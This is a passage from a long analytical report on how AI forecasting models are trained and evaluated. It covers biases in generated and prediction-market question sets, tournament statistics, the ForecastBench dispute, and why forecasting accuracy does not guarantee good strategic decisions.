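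In the same example, predicting every rare event perfectly would improve the average score by only 0.024, while lowering the score on the coin-flip half from 0.25 to 0.15 would improve the average by 0.05. Training on a mixed set therefore rewards a model less for learning about rare events, even though one of them might matter more to a strategist than all the coin flips combined.

Judging forecasters by their calibration can penalise insight. In the papal example, Paleka and colleagues compare a forecaster who gives every cardinal the base rate of 1% with one who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second is less well calibrated but more useful, and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

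### Questions written by language models

A language model can write questions from news by reading an article and asking what will happen next, as in the five-rule comparison and the work by Bosse and colleagues. It can also take an outcome reported in an article and write a question that the outcome answers. This second method brings back a bias towards questions whose answer is yes, because newspapers report schools that close and rarely mention those that stay open.

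Generating questions from news after the event also produces questions that nobody would have asked beforehand. In one set generated from daily news, a question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, and that detail gives away the answer. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on this set without giving it any news, and it chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, balanced so that guessing would give 50%, the same method reached only 55% and 59%, respectively.

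OpenForecaster's questions also came from articles that reported the answer, and more than 40% of those selected contained the answer. Chandak and colleagues had a model rewrite these questions to remove it, then deleted any that still contained it. They trained copies of one model on three versions of the data. The copy trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting. The copy trained on 30,000 questions with the answers removed improved, and the one trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved more. But searching for the exact answer can't catch questions that hint at it in other words.

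Articles attached to a question can also reveal the outcome. In an audit by 47 specialists, *LEAF* (2026) found such leaks in 8.6% of events, and automated fact-checking reduced that share to 1.6%.

Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their automated rulings, and the expert found four errors. Two rulings gave the wrong answer, and two should have annulled the question, meaning cancelled it because no proper ruling was possible. They estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. They estimate that 3.9% of their questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. The plausible range for their figure extends to 8.4%, so the sample is too small to show that the generated questions needed annulling less often.

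Even a low error rate matters for unlikely events. If a share η of rulings is reversed at random, an event with probability p will appear in the data with probability

η + (1 − 2η)p

With η at 2%, an event with a 20% chance appears to have a 21% chance, which hardly matters. An event with a 1% chance appears to have a 3% chance, so the reward would teach a model to forecast three times the true risk.

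Real errors in resolving questions are probably not random. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to its sanctions lists. The models resolving it searched the web, found no report of this and wrongly concluded that it hadn't happened. If such mistakes are common, training would teach a model to underestimate how often obscure official decisions happen.

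Generated questions also cluster around the same events. Bosse and colleagues' set has 121 questions about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 about oversight of Iran's nuclear programme. They compared random pairs within each topic and found no duplicates, but questions with different wording can share an outcome. Three of their hurricane questions asked about the number of named storms, the number of major hurricanes and the total energy of the same Atlantic season. A quiet autumn could make all three resolve to no, so they provide much less evidence than three unrelated questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) checked OpenForecaster's data for repeats across its training and test sets and found no identical questions, but its method could not detect two differently worded questions about one event.

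### Questions taken from prediction markets

Questions taken from prediction markets reflect what traders like to bet on. Of the 914 Polymarket questions in ForecastBench, 468 were about sport and 12 about security and defence, according to Paleka and colleagues. Another 509 questions in the benchmark asked whether a share price would rise. Bosse and colleagues advise against questions about share prices because better research should rarely help anyone beat the market. Training on such questions would therefore supply mostly noise. Developers also know ForecastBench's question types, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out, and can train models specifically for them.

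Polymarket remains a popular source for training. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment built from 1,568 Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. The articles cover far more of the world than the questions do, but the model gets a reward only for forecasts on the questions.

Levy trained small models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, and has since found that this kind of training brings quick gains on similar questions but carries over poorly to others. This may be because people write a lot about heavily traded questions, so a model can learn to look for someone else's forecast instead of making its own. That habit fails on questions few people discuss. Levy published no figures for this finding, and the training used market prices as labels, so the labels may explain some of the failure, rather than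 the choice of questions.

Chandak and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold and another on 20,000 open-ended questions generated from news, then tested both on open-ended questions. Training on the Manifold questions raised the Brier-type score from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on the open-ended ones raised it to 0.086. This suggests that training on market questions carries over poorly to a different format. But the Manifold questions went back five years, so the model's original training data may have included many of the answers, which would have left it little need to forecast.

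*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, so a model trained to match them would learn to be too cautious about politics. The paper also finds that calibration varies with the time left before a market resolves and the size of trades.

### Strategic questions that no set contains

Many of the questions a strategist most needs answered don't pass the filters. The most important are about actions not taken, such as what would have happened if the president had joined the Iran talks. Bosse and colleagues suggest generating conditional questions, such as whether an outcome will follow if a government adopts a policy. That would help, but a developer could score only the forecasts for policies that governments adopt, and governments tend to adopt policies they expect to work.

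Other outcomes stay hidden. A government may never reveal whether it was bluffing, and when a threatened war doesn't break out, no one can establish whether deterrence prevented it. Companies rarely publish the results of private decisions. Journalists also stop writing about a company after it closes, so a model that generates questions from later news is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue that year. A forecaster could still have been asked that question before the company closed.

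A question set also leaves out events that nobody thought to ask about. OpenForecaster can give an unexpected answer, but only to a question it is given, and a model writes those questions from news that has already been published.

Training sets favour questions about public events with near deadlines, so the questions they leave out are not a random sample. A strategist often has to judge private intentions, distant outcomes and the effects of their own choices, which these sets underrepresent.

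### Whether the bias can be corrected

Reweighting works when a set has too many answers of one kind and the developer knows the true proportions. Suppose half the questions in a set resolve yes, but only 20% of such questions do in the world. The developer can count each yes question 0.4 times and each no question 1.6 times. This restores the right base rate, but 1,000 questions weighted this way carry only about as much information as 735 ordinary ones.

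Reweighting can't fix the six-month set in the earlier example, because none of its questions resolved "no". It also assumes that the "yes" questions in the set resemble those outside it, which is false if the set contains only the events that happened fastest. Reweighting also requires the true proportions of "yes" and "no" outcomes, which nobody knows for strategic questions. Some developers instead take generated questions and add copies altered to resolve the other way. That stops a model from always answering "yes", but a balanced set would teach it a base rate of 50%, which may be just as wrong.

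Base-rate baselines help a developer detect the problem, but they don't change what the model learns, and they can't measure its performance on missing questions.

Question sets written by experts could cover some of the gaps, because experts can start from a decision and ask what it depends on. Their judgment also adds to automated checks. When Bosse and colleagues asked experienced forecasters to review 149 of their generated questions, the reviewers rejected 25 as trivial or uninteresting and 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. But experts face the same limits on wording and time, and they work slowly. Ruling on a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance, so 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours, not counting the time to write them. A developer could therefore more easily get a few hundred expert questions for testing a model than the thousands needed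 to train one.

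## What forecasting tournaments show about skill and luck

A few hundred expert-written questions can show that one forecaster is better than another only if the difference is large. Forecasting tournaments, in which many people or programs answer the same questions, show that people differ in skill in ways that last for years. But the best AI systems and the best people are now so close in skill that a hundred questions aren't enough to tell which are better.

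### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a series of tournaments on world politics. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, IARPA paid five university groups to forecast the same events by any method they liked, and the group with the best Brier score won. The Good Judgment Project, whose forecasters were volunteers, won in each of the first two years.

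In experiments reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 2,246 people in the project to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, to join a team of up to 25, or to trade in a prediction market. Some also took a 45-minute probability course that taught them to start from base rates and to average several estimates. The questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, stayed open for about three months on average. Everyone who answered at least 25 questions in a year received the same payment, regardless of accuracy.

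After the first year, the researchers took the 60 best performers, about 2% of the total, called them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of their own. The table shows average scores in the second year on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. On yes-or-no questions, it is twice the usual Brier score.

| Group in the second year | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
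|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week of a question, the superforecasters were already about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in the last.

The top 60 forecasters from the first year did not, as a group, fall back towards the average in the second, though they should have if their first results had been mostly luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports this pattern two years in a row. But the researchers had also given them unusually able teammates, which would have raised their scores even if some of their early success was luck.

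Individual rankings moved more than the group average did. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, and reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. With that correlation, forecasters two standard deviations above average in one year would, on average, be 1.3 above in the next. If scores follow a bell curve, about 27% of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. The elite teams and a looser definition of keeping superforecaster status may each explain part of the difference between 27% and 70%.

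*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) provides cleaner evidence because it excludes the elite teams. The researchers studied 743 people who took part in both years and adjusted each score for the difficulty of the question. After the first 25 questions closed, they picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had each answered about 15 of those questions. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart. People who did well on one region or type of question also tended to do well on others, which suggests a general skill as well as knowledge of particular countries.

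Some of that consistency probably came from circumstances. The researchers moved many people to new conditions for the second year, but others kept the same training and team arrangements. Working in a team correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.30) than intelligence or political knowledge did (0.22 each), so a person's score partly reflects the people around them. Commitment mattered too, since everyone in the analysis had stayed for two years and made at least 30 forecasts.

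Mellers and colleagues also measured how consistently the questions ranked the same people, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.88. Shorter tests rank people less consistently. By the standard formula for shortening a test, 25 questions would give a consistency of 0.5 to 0.6, so luck would account for 40% to 50% of the variation in average scores.

### Bias, information and noise

An average score doesn't show why one forecaster is better than another. In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Ville Satopää and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, developed a model that attributes differences in accuracy to three causes. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecaster's evidence that bears on the outcome. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, such as when someone reads the same evidence differently on different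 days.

Suppose most people's evidence supports a 70% chance for each event in a large set. A well-informed person could tell that the chance is really 90% for half of the events and 50% for the other half.

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always says 70% | 0.21 |
| Biased: always says 80% | 0.22 |
| Noisy: says 60% or 80% at random | 0.22 |
| Better informed: says 50% or 90% correctly | 0.17 |

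Bias and noise do equal harm here, but averaging many forecasts corrects only the noise. It brings noisy forecasts back to 70% but leaves biased ones at 80%, however many there are, so bias needs a different remedy.

To estimate bias, information and noise from real forecasts, Satopää and colleagues assume that an event happens when a hidden variable is above zero. The variable follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the forecaster observes a signal related to it. Bias is a shift in the signal's average, information is the signal's covariance with the hidden variable, and noise is any further variance. The forecaster turns the signal into a probability as if it had no bias or noise. For events with an even chance, a forecaster with information of 0.5 and no bias or noise has an expected Brier score of 0.167. Adding noise of 0.5 worsens the score to 0.232, which is not much better than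 answering 50% every time.

When applied to the Good Judgment Project, the model attributed part of the benefit of training, teamwork and elite teams to reduced noise. In the comparison of five scoring rules described earlier, by contrast, a language model improved more through reduced bias than through better information. A developer can reduce a language model's noise by averaging several sampled answers, which is about as easy as reducing its bias and easier than adding information.

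### How many questions it takes to see a difference

If events each have an even chance of happening, an ideal forecaster answers 50% every time and always scores 0.25. A second forecaster is off by ten points in a random direction, answering 40% or 60%, and so scores 0.16 when the error is toward the actual outcome and 0.36 when it is away from it. The second forecaster is worse by 0.01 on average, but the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.1.

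The number of independent questions that gives a tester an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 sets the level of significance and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance. The number rises steeply as the errors get smaller.

| Size of the random error | Average cost in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
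| 20 points | 0.04 | about 200 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | about 780 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | about 3,100 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | about 20,000 |

The Good Judgment Project could identify good forecasters early because its participants differed so much in skill. By the same formula, it would take about 54 questions to distinguish a typical member of the best 100 from a typical member of the worst 100, if their scores vary independently.

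Gaps between AI models in published comparisons are often much smaller. The model that Afifi and colleagues trained beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.002. If the difference between the two also varied by 0.1 per question, confirming that lead would take nearly 20,000 questions, but the team had collected fewer than 2,400 for training and testing combined.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. If 780 questions came in groups of five, with each group about a single event, and the score differences within each group had a correlation of 0.5, the 780 questions would contain as much information as 260 independent ones.

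### Why the winner is often not the best forecaster

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2021), the probability theorist David Aldous simulated a tournament with many contestants and found that, because of luck, the winner was often not among the most accurate forecasters. In a match between only two people, the more accurate forecaster will probably get the better score.

Suppose a tournament has 100 questions about even-chance events. The ideal forecaster scores exactly 0.25. Someone who is off by ten points in random directions beats that score only if at least 56 of the errors are toward the actual outcome, which has a probability of about 14%. But among 100 such people, about 14 will beat the ideal forecaster, and the luckiest will typically have 62 errors toward the actual outcome.

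| Size of the random error | Expected Brier score | Chance of beating the ideal forecaster | Typical score of the luckiest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |
| 10 points | 0.260 | 14% | 0.236 |
| 20 points | 0.290 | 1.8% | 0.242 |
| 30 points | 0.340 | 0.1% | 0.268 |

The winner will usually be someone whose forecasts are off by 10 or 20 points. Ideal forecasters all give the same answers, so none can pull ahead by luck. Very inaccurate forecasters vary the most, but their errors lower their scores too much for luck to make up the difference.

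Tournaments can still measure skill despite Aldous's result. Forecasters who are off by 30 points almost never win in this example. Someone who keeps finishing near the top over several tournaments is probably very good, but a single first place isn't proof of skill. The Good Judgment Project's procedure was sounder because it selected 60 people at once and then tested them on new questions.

### What prizes for rank reward

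A contestant can sometimes improve their chance of winning a forecasting tournament by exaggerating. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and a prize goes to whoever has the best Brier score on that one question. If all ten answer honestly, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them answers 80% instead, that person wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Exaggerating worsens their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22 but makes them seven times as likely to win. The Brier score is proper, meaning that honest answers get the best expected score, but a contestant who is trying to finish first still has a reason to exaggerate.

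Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). For each event, the organizer holds a lottery among the n forecasters, in which a better score gives a slightly better chance:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The scores here run from 0 to 1, and higher is better, as in 1 − (p − y)². The grand prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. In the example with ten forecasters, the one who answers 80% has a 10.5% chance of winning the lottery if the event happens and an 8.5% chance if it doesn't, for an average of 9.9%, compared with 10% for an honest answer. If the events are independent, forecasters are most likely to win the grand prize if they maximize their chance in each lottery, so honesty is again the best strategy.

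However, the lotteries add more luck. The difference between a 10% and a 9.9% chance of winning shows up in a count of wins only after a very large number of events. Organizers can also avoid the problem the lotteries address by paying everyone the same, as the Good Judgment Project did, although its leaderboards still gave people a reason to care about their rank.

Exaggerating forecasts doesn't always help in contests that rank forecasters by their total scores over hundreds of questions, because one confident mistake can lose more points than many bold successes gain. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of its own tournaments and other research, reports that prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 tended to place higher if their makers had capped extreme forecasts (a correlation of 0.48).

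The same incentive could enter training. If a developer had a model make eight attempts at a question and reinforced only the best-scoring one, an attempt that answered 100% would beat seven honest answers of 70% seven times in ten. GRPO avoids this if it doesn't divide by the spread of the scores, because the size of each update then depends on how much better an attempt scored, not just on whether it came first.

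### AI systems against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison between people and machines, a series of tournaments now called FutureEval. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 round, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their record on its site, answered 99 of the same questions.

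The organizers took several precautions. They used the questions that the professionals did not answer to choose the ten best bots, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the choice. They also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the results with a head-to-head score:

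100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome ÷ professional team's probability)

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
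| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 94% of the time. The interval in the table is an estimate from that p-value.

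The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be luck, since the two intervals don't come close to overlapping. But the change from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be luck, because Wilson gives it a p-value of 0.784.

Given how much the spring scores varied, 99 questions were enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 5 points or more, so these results don't show that the teams are exactly equal either. Confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,700 questions, and a gap of 0.26 would take about 38,000.

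Other results from the two seasons still favour the professionals. In spring, they outscored the bot team on 64% of the questions, which would be very unlikely if the teams were equally likely to win each one. The averages were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The average score deserves more weight than the number of wins as a measure of accuracy, since a forecaster can win more often just by being a little bolder. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot in spring. In summer, professionals held the top four places and six of the top ten.

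The bots' results also depended on the type of question. In spring they scored −2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions, but +3.47 on numerical questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. If the pattern is real, the bots are stronger at estimating quantities, which people may find slow work, than at answering the yes-or-no political questions that most resemble strategic judgment.

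Combining more bots did not help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten. Averaging cancels errors only when forecasters make different mistakes, and many of these bots use the same models and news services.

These tournaments show how well complete AI systems forecast, but they give little evidence about training on resolved questions. The leading bots mostly combined general-purpose frontier models with search tools. Mantic's bot came fourth among the bots in spring, but it is unclear whether the bot used the model Mantic had trained on outcomes.

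### The dispute over ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The top-ranked AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named system to pass the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters had still led on those questions in the spring by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50.

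Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' services, raised objections to ForecastBench in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had answered the benchmark's questions only once, in July 2024, and had worked mostly alone, rarely updating their forecasts. The AI systems have kept improving since then. The benchmark also includes many questions about sport, weather and financial data, and it shows forecasters the market price for market questions. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

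Hatch adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters and the newer models have answered none of the same questions. That makes their scores harder to compare. When two forecasters answer the same questions, unexpected outcomes affect both their scores and cancel out in the comparison. Suppose events have a 20% chance and everyone forecasts them about right. Each forecaster's Brier scores then have a standard deviation of 0.24. If two forecasters answer different questions, each must answer about 9,000 for a researcher to detect a gap of 0.01 between their average scores. ForecastBench reduces the problem by adjusting each score for the difficulty of the question, but the adjustment adds its own uncertainty.

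Superforecasters raised a further objection in a survey, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. New AI systems enter the benchmark every two weeks, they argued, so one will eventually pass the human score by chance. This is another example of Aldous's paradox, since hundreds of systems are compared with one fixed score.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already warned in its announcement that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time and that the results are "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". It also announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Its test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The test therefore found no clear difference, but this does not show that the forecasters are equally good.

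*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, checked several of the objections against 423,396 resolved market forecasts. A forecaster who submitted the market price shown in the prompt would have scored 70.9 in August 2026, and three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, so neither result comes from copying the price alone.

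Dominus also tested whether the superforecasters had received an easier or harder mix of market questions. Correcting for the mix changed their score by only 0.0006, much too small a difference to affect the comparison. That answers part of Hatch's objection, but it can't show how superforecasters would do on today's questions.

Dominus then asked whether any forecaster had beaten the market price. Out of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better only without the correction. Dominus argues that testing those two separately is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, since nobody chose them for their score on this benchmark, but less convincing for Cassi's system,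 which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it was already the highest-ranked AI system.

The comparison with humans rests on little data. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. Cassi leads them by about 0.005 on a Brier scale that subtracts the market's own error, but the intervals Dominus reports imply a margin of error of about 0.024 either way. Cassi's bot also finished below all ten professionals on the 99 shared questions in the spring FutureEval tournament. That result has a wide margin of error too, and the bot probably used an earlier version of the system.

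Good Judgment points to a separate Financial Times test of forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system only matched the market, while superforecasters did better by giving a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. But this test can't settle the matter either, because the Federal Reserve makes only about eight of these decisions a year and the difference in scores is small. When an event happens, a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by 0.0064 on the Brier score.

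The evidence suggests that AI systems predict about as well as human forecasters on short-range public questions, though humans may still be slightly better. No one has yet published a test of AI systems against full superforecaster teams on the same questions, at the same time and with repeated updates to the forecasts.

### Cup placings and trading profits

Some people cite prizes and profits as evidence that AI systems forecast well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that an AI system from Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, behind two people, and concludes that humans and AI systems are in "a statistical dead heat". The cup had only about 50 questions and more than 1,100 human entrants, so luck strongly affected who finished third.

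*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI systems held five of the top ten places in the next cup, including first. Several high places are stronger evidence of skill than one, but the five systems may share underlying models, in which case their successes are not independent. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, doubted a year earlier that AI could compete and now thinks it is close to the best human forecasters, but compares these results to exhibition matches.

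Large trading profits can come from luck, even though the money is real. Astral Codex Ten repeats a claim that someone turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, a prediction market, which is a gain of about 57,000 times. A person with no skill who bets at fair odds has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this, whatever their strategy. If 1,000 such people had tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would be under 2%. If 100,000 had tried, it could be as high as 83%. A reader who hears only about the winner can't tell these cases apart, a problem known as survivorship bias.

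A skilled trader could also make such a gain without extraordinary talent. Suppose a trader divides all its money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to its own probabilities. Before fees, each bet multiplies the money by the trader's probability for the actual outcome divided by the market's. A trader who beat the market by an average of 5 head-to-head points would turn $35 into $2 million in about 220 bets, if the markets were large enough to take the money.

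The full betting record would help distinguish skill from luck. A steady profit over hundreds of independent bets would be good evidence of skill, but winning sixteen all-or-nothing bets in a row would not. A fair test would also count every account that used the same method, including those that lost their money and closed. Even then, a profit doesn't show that training helped, because the untrained model also made a profit in the backtest by Turtel and colleagues.

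### How many outcomes a reward needs

Luck affects training rewards just as it affects tournament scores. A model might answer 50% on some even-chance questions and 40% or 60% on others. On any one question, the 40% or 60% answer earns a better reward than 50% half the time. Over a batch of 64 independent questions, answering 50% earns the better average reward about 81% of the time, and over 780 questions it does so about 99.7% of the time.

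Extra attempts at the same question don't reduce this luck. Afifi and colleagues scored eight attempts at each of 64 questions per batch, giving 512 rewards but only 64 outcomes. The extra attempts help the software compare different forecasts, but an unforeseeable upset affects all eight.

If each update is small, however, no single one has to be right, because mistaken updates partly cancel over a whole training run. The total number of independent outcomes therefore matters most. By the earlier formula, the 10,000 market questions in the 2025 Polymarket study would be enough to detect an error of about 3 points that affected every forecast, and the 5,120 questions in *Future-as-Label* would be enough to detect one of about 4 points. Repeating questions adds no new outcomes, and a model that sees the same ones too often may start to memorize which unlikely outcomes happened.

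Developers can also mistake luck for skill when they choose which version of a model to keep. If they save 20 versions during training and pick the one with the best test score, that score will usually overstate the version's ability. They can correct for this by testing the chosen version on new questions, just as Metaculus picks its bot team on one set of questions and scores it on another.

Errors are hardest to detect in skills that only a few questions require. If 2% of a set of 10,000 questions depend on judging whether a government is bluffing, the model gets 200 relevant outcomes. That is enough to reliably detect errors of about 20 percentage points, but not errors of 5 or 10. To detect a 10-point error, a developer would need about 39,000 questions with the same 2% share.

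## Whether forecasting skill carries over to strategic decisions

Resolved forecasts can score only some of the work that goes into a strategic decision. Suppose a government is deciding whether to stop its companies from selling chip-making machines to a rival country. It wants to slow the rival's production of advanced chips without losing too much trade. Officials have to find the options, forecast the results of each, decide how much each result matters and anticipate how others will react.

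| Part of the decision | Example | What a resolved forecast can score |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the options | Someone suggests a joint ban with allies | Nothing, because a forecast needs a question that someone has already asked |
| Forecasting the results | The chance that the rival builds its own machines within five years, with and without a ban | Only the forecast for the option the government chooses |
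| Valuing the results | How much lost trade a year's delay is worth | Nothing, because no event settles it |
| Anticipating reactions | Whether the rival stops exporting a key mineral within six months | Reactions to the chosen option, often within months |

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) shows that an honest forecast can lead to a bad decision if the question lumps together outcomes that call for different actions. Suppose a ban is worth $5 billion to a government and has a 40% chance of provoking a rival to retaliate. If the rival would only impose a tariff that costs $1 billion, the expected cost is $0.4 billion and the ban is worthwhile. But if there is a 30% chance of the tariff and a 10% chance of a mineral embargo that costs $60 billion, the expected cost is $6.3 billion and the ban is a mistake. A forecast of 40% for "Will the rival retaliate?" earns the same expected score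 in both cases.

### How a better score can go with worse choices

Even when someone has asked the right question, the more accurate forecaster isn't always the more useful one. For example, a farmer decides each night whether to cover a crop. Failing to cover it before a frost costs 7, and covering it needlessly costs 3. If the chance of frost is p, leaving the crop uncovered costs 7p on average and covering it costs 3(1 − p), so the farmer should cover it when p is above 30%. In this example, half the nights have a 20% chance of frost and the other half have an 80% chance.

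| Forecaster | Forecast on 20% nights | Forecast on 80% nights | Expected Brier score | Average cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 80% | 0.167 | 1.5 |
| B | 20% | 55% | 0.191 | 1.0 |

Forecaster A has the better Brier score, but following its forecasts costs the farmer 50% more than following Forecaster B's. A's error is small but puts the forecast on the wrong side of the 30% threshold, while B's much larger error never changes the farmer's decision.

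*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) used real forecasts from a conventional weather model and a machine-learning one to simulate decisions about frost protection, heat protection and wind power. The model with the better forecasts did not reliably produce the better decisions, and which model led to better decisions could change even between similar tasks. Raeth and Ludwig found no published costs for these decisions, so they made up plausible ones.

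A developer who knows the losses each decision could lead to can fix this by scoring a forecast on the loss from acting on it, which is a proper scoring rule as long as the losses are bounded. But officials rarely agree on the losses from an export ban, and different governments would need different rules. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) adds that a forecaster can have a good Brier score and still be too overconfident for anyone to weigh its probabilities against possible losses.

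*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) tested forecasting and decision-making in the same people. For a year from March 2022, teams forecast how 100 stocks and funds would rank against each other over the next four weeks, and also chose how to invest in them. The paper found no clear connection between the two skills. On average, the best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios, while the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts. Among the top teams, forecasting rank explained only about 10% of the variation in investment rank. This is weak evidence about strategic decisions, because markets leave little room for skill and a year's returns depend heavily on luck. The result does support Xu and colleagues' advice to report forecast scores separately from investment returns.

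### Why outcomes after a decision don't show its effect

If a government bans sales of machines to a rival, nobody will learn whether the rival would have built its own without the ban. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) shows that an ordinary proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts when only those for the chosen action can be checked. An adviser may gain by misreporting to steer the choice.

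A developer may fail to learn the effect of bans from past decisions, even though governments banned some sales and allowed others. The following table illustrates this with invented figures for 200 cases, showing how often the rival went on to build its own machines.

| Rival's position before the decision | With a ban | Without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
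| Close to success | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| All cases | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

A ban raises a rival's chance of success by 10 percentage points whatever the rival's position, perhaps because its companies invest more once they can't import. Yet overall, rivals succeeded less often after bans than without them, because governments mostly used bans against rivals that were far behind. The rival's position is a confounder because it affects both whether a government imposes a ban and whether the rival succeeds.

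A model that doesn't know the rival's position gets the best expected reward by forecasting a 40% chance that the rival succeeds when there is a ban and a 60% chance when there isn't. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a government that compared them would conclude that bans work. Bans actually help the rivals, since 55% would have succeeded if governments had imposed bans in all 200 cases, compared with 45% if they had imposed none. Training would still penalize the model for giving the 55% figure that the government needs, because forecasting 55% for the cases with a ban would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.24 to about 0.26.

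*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on proposals to govern by prediction market, uses a medical example to show that market prices can reflect correlation without causation. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. A trader should therefore pay less for a bet on someone's death if that person has high vitamin D, even if the vitamin does nothing. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by Dynomight, compares markets on conditional questions to observational studies, which have the same weakness.

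Better research can reduce the error. If a model found out how close each rival was, it would forecast 30% with a ban and 20% without for those far behind, and the 10-point difference would be the ban's true effect. But governments often act on secret intelligence, which a model can't adjust for.

### Partial remedies

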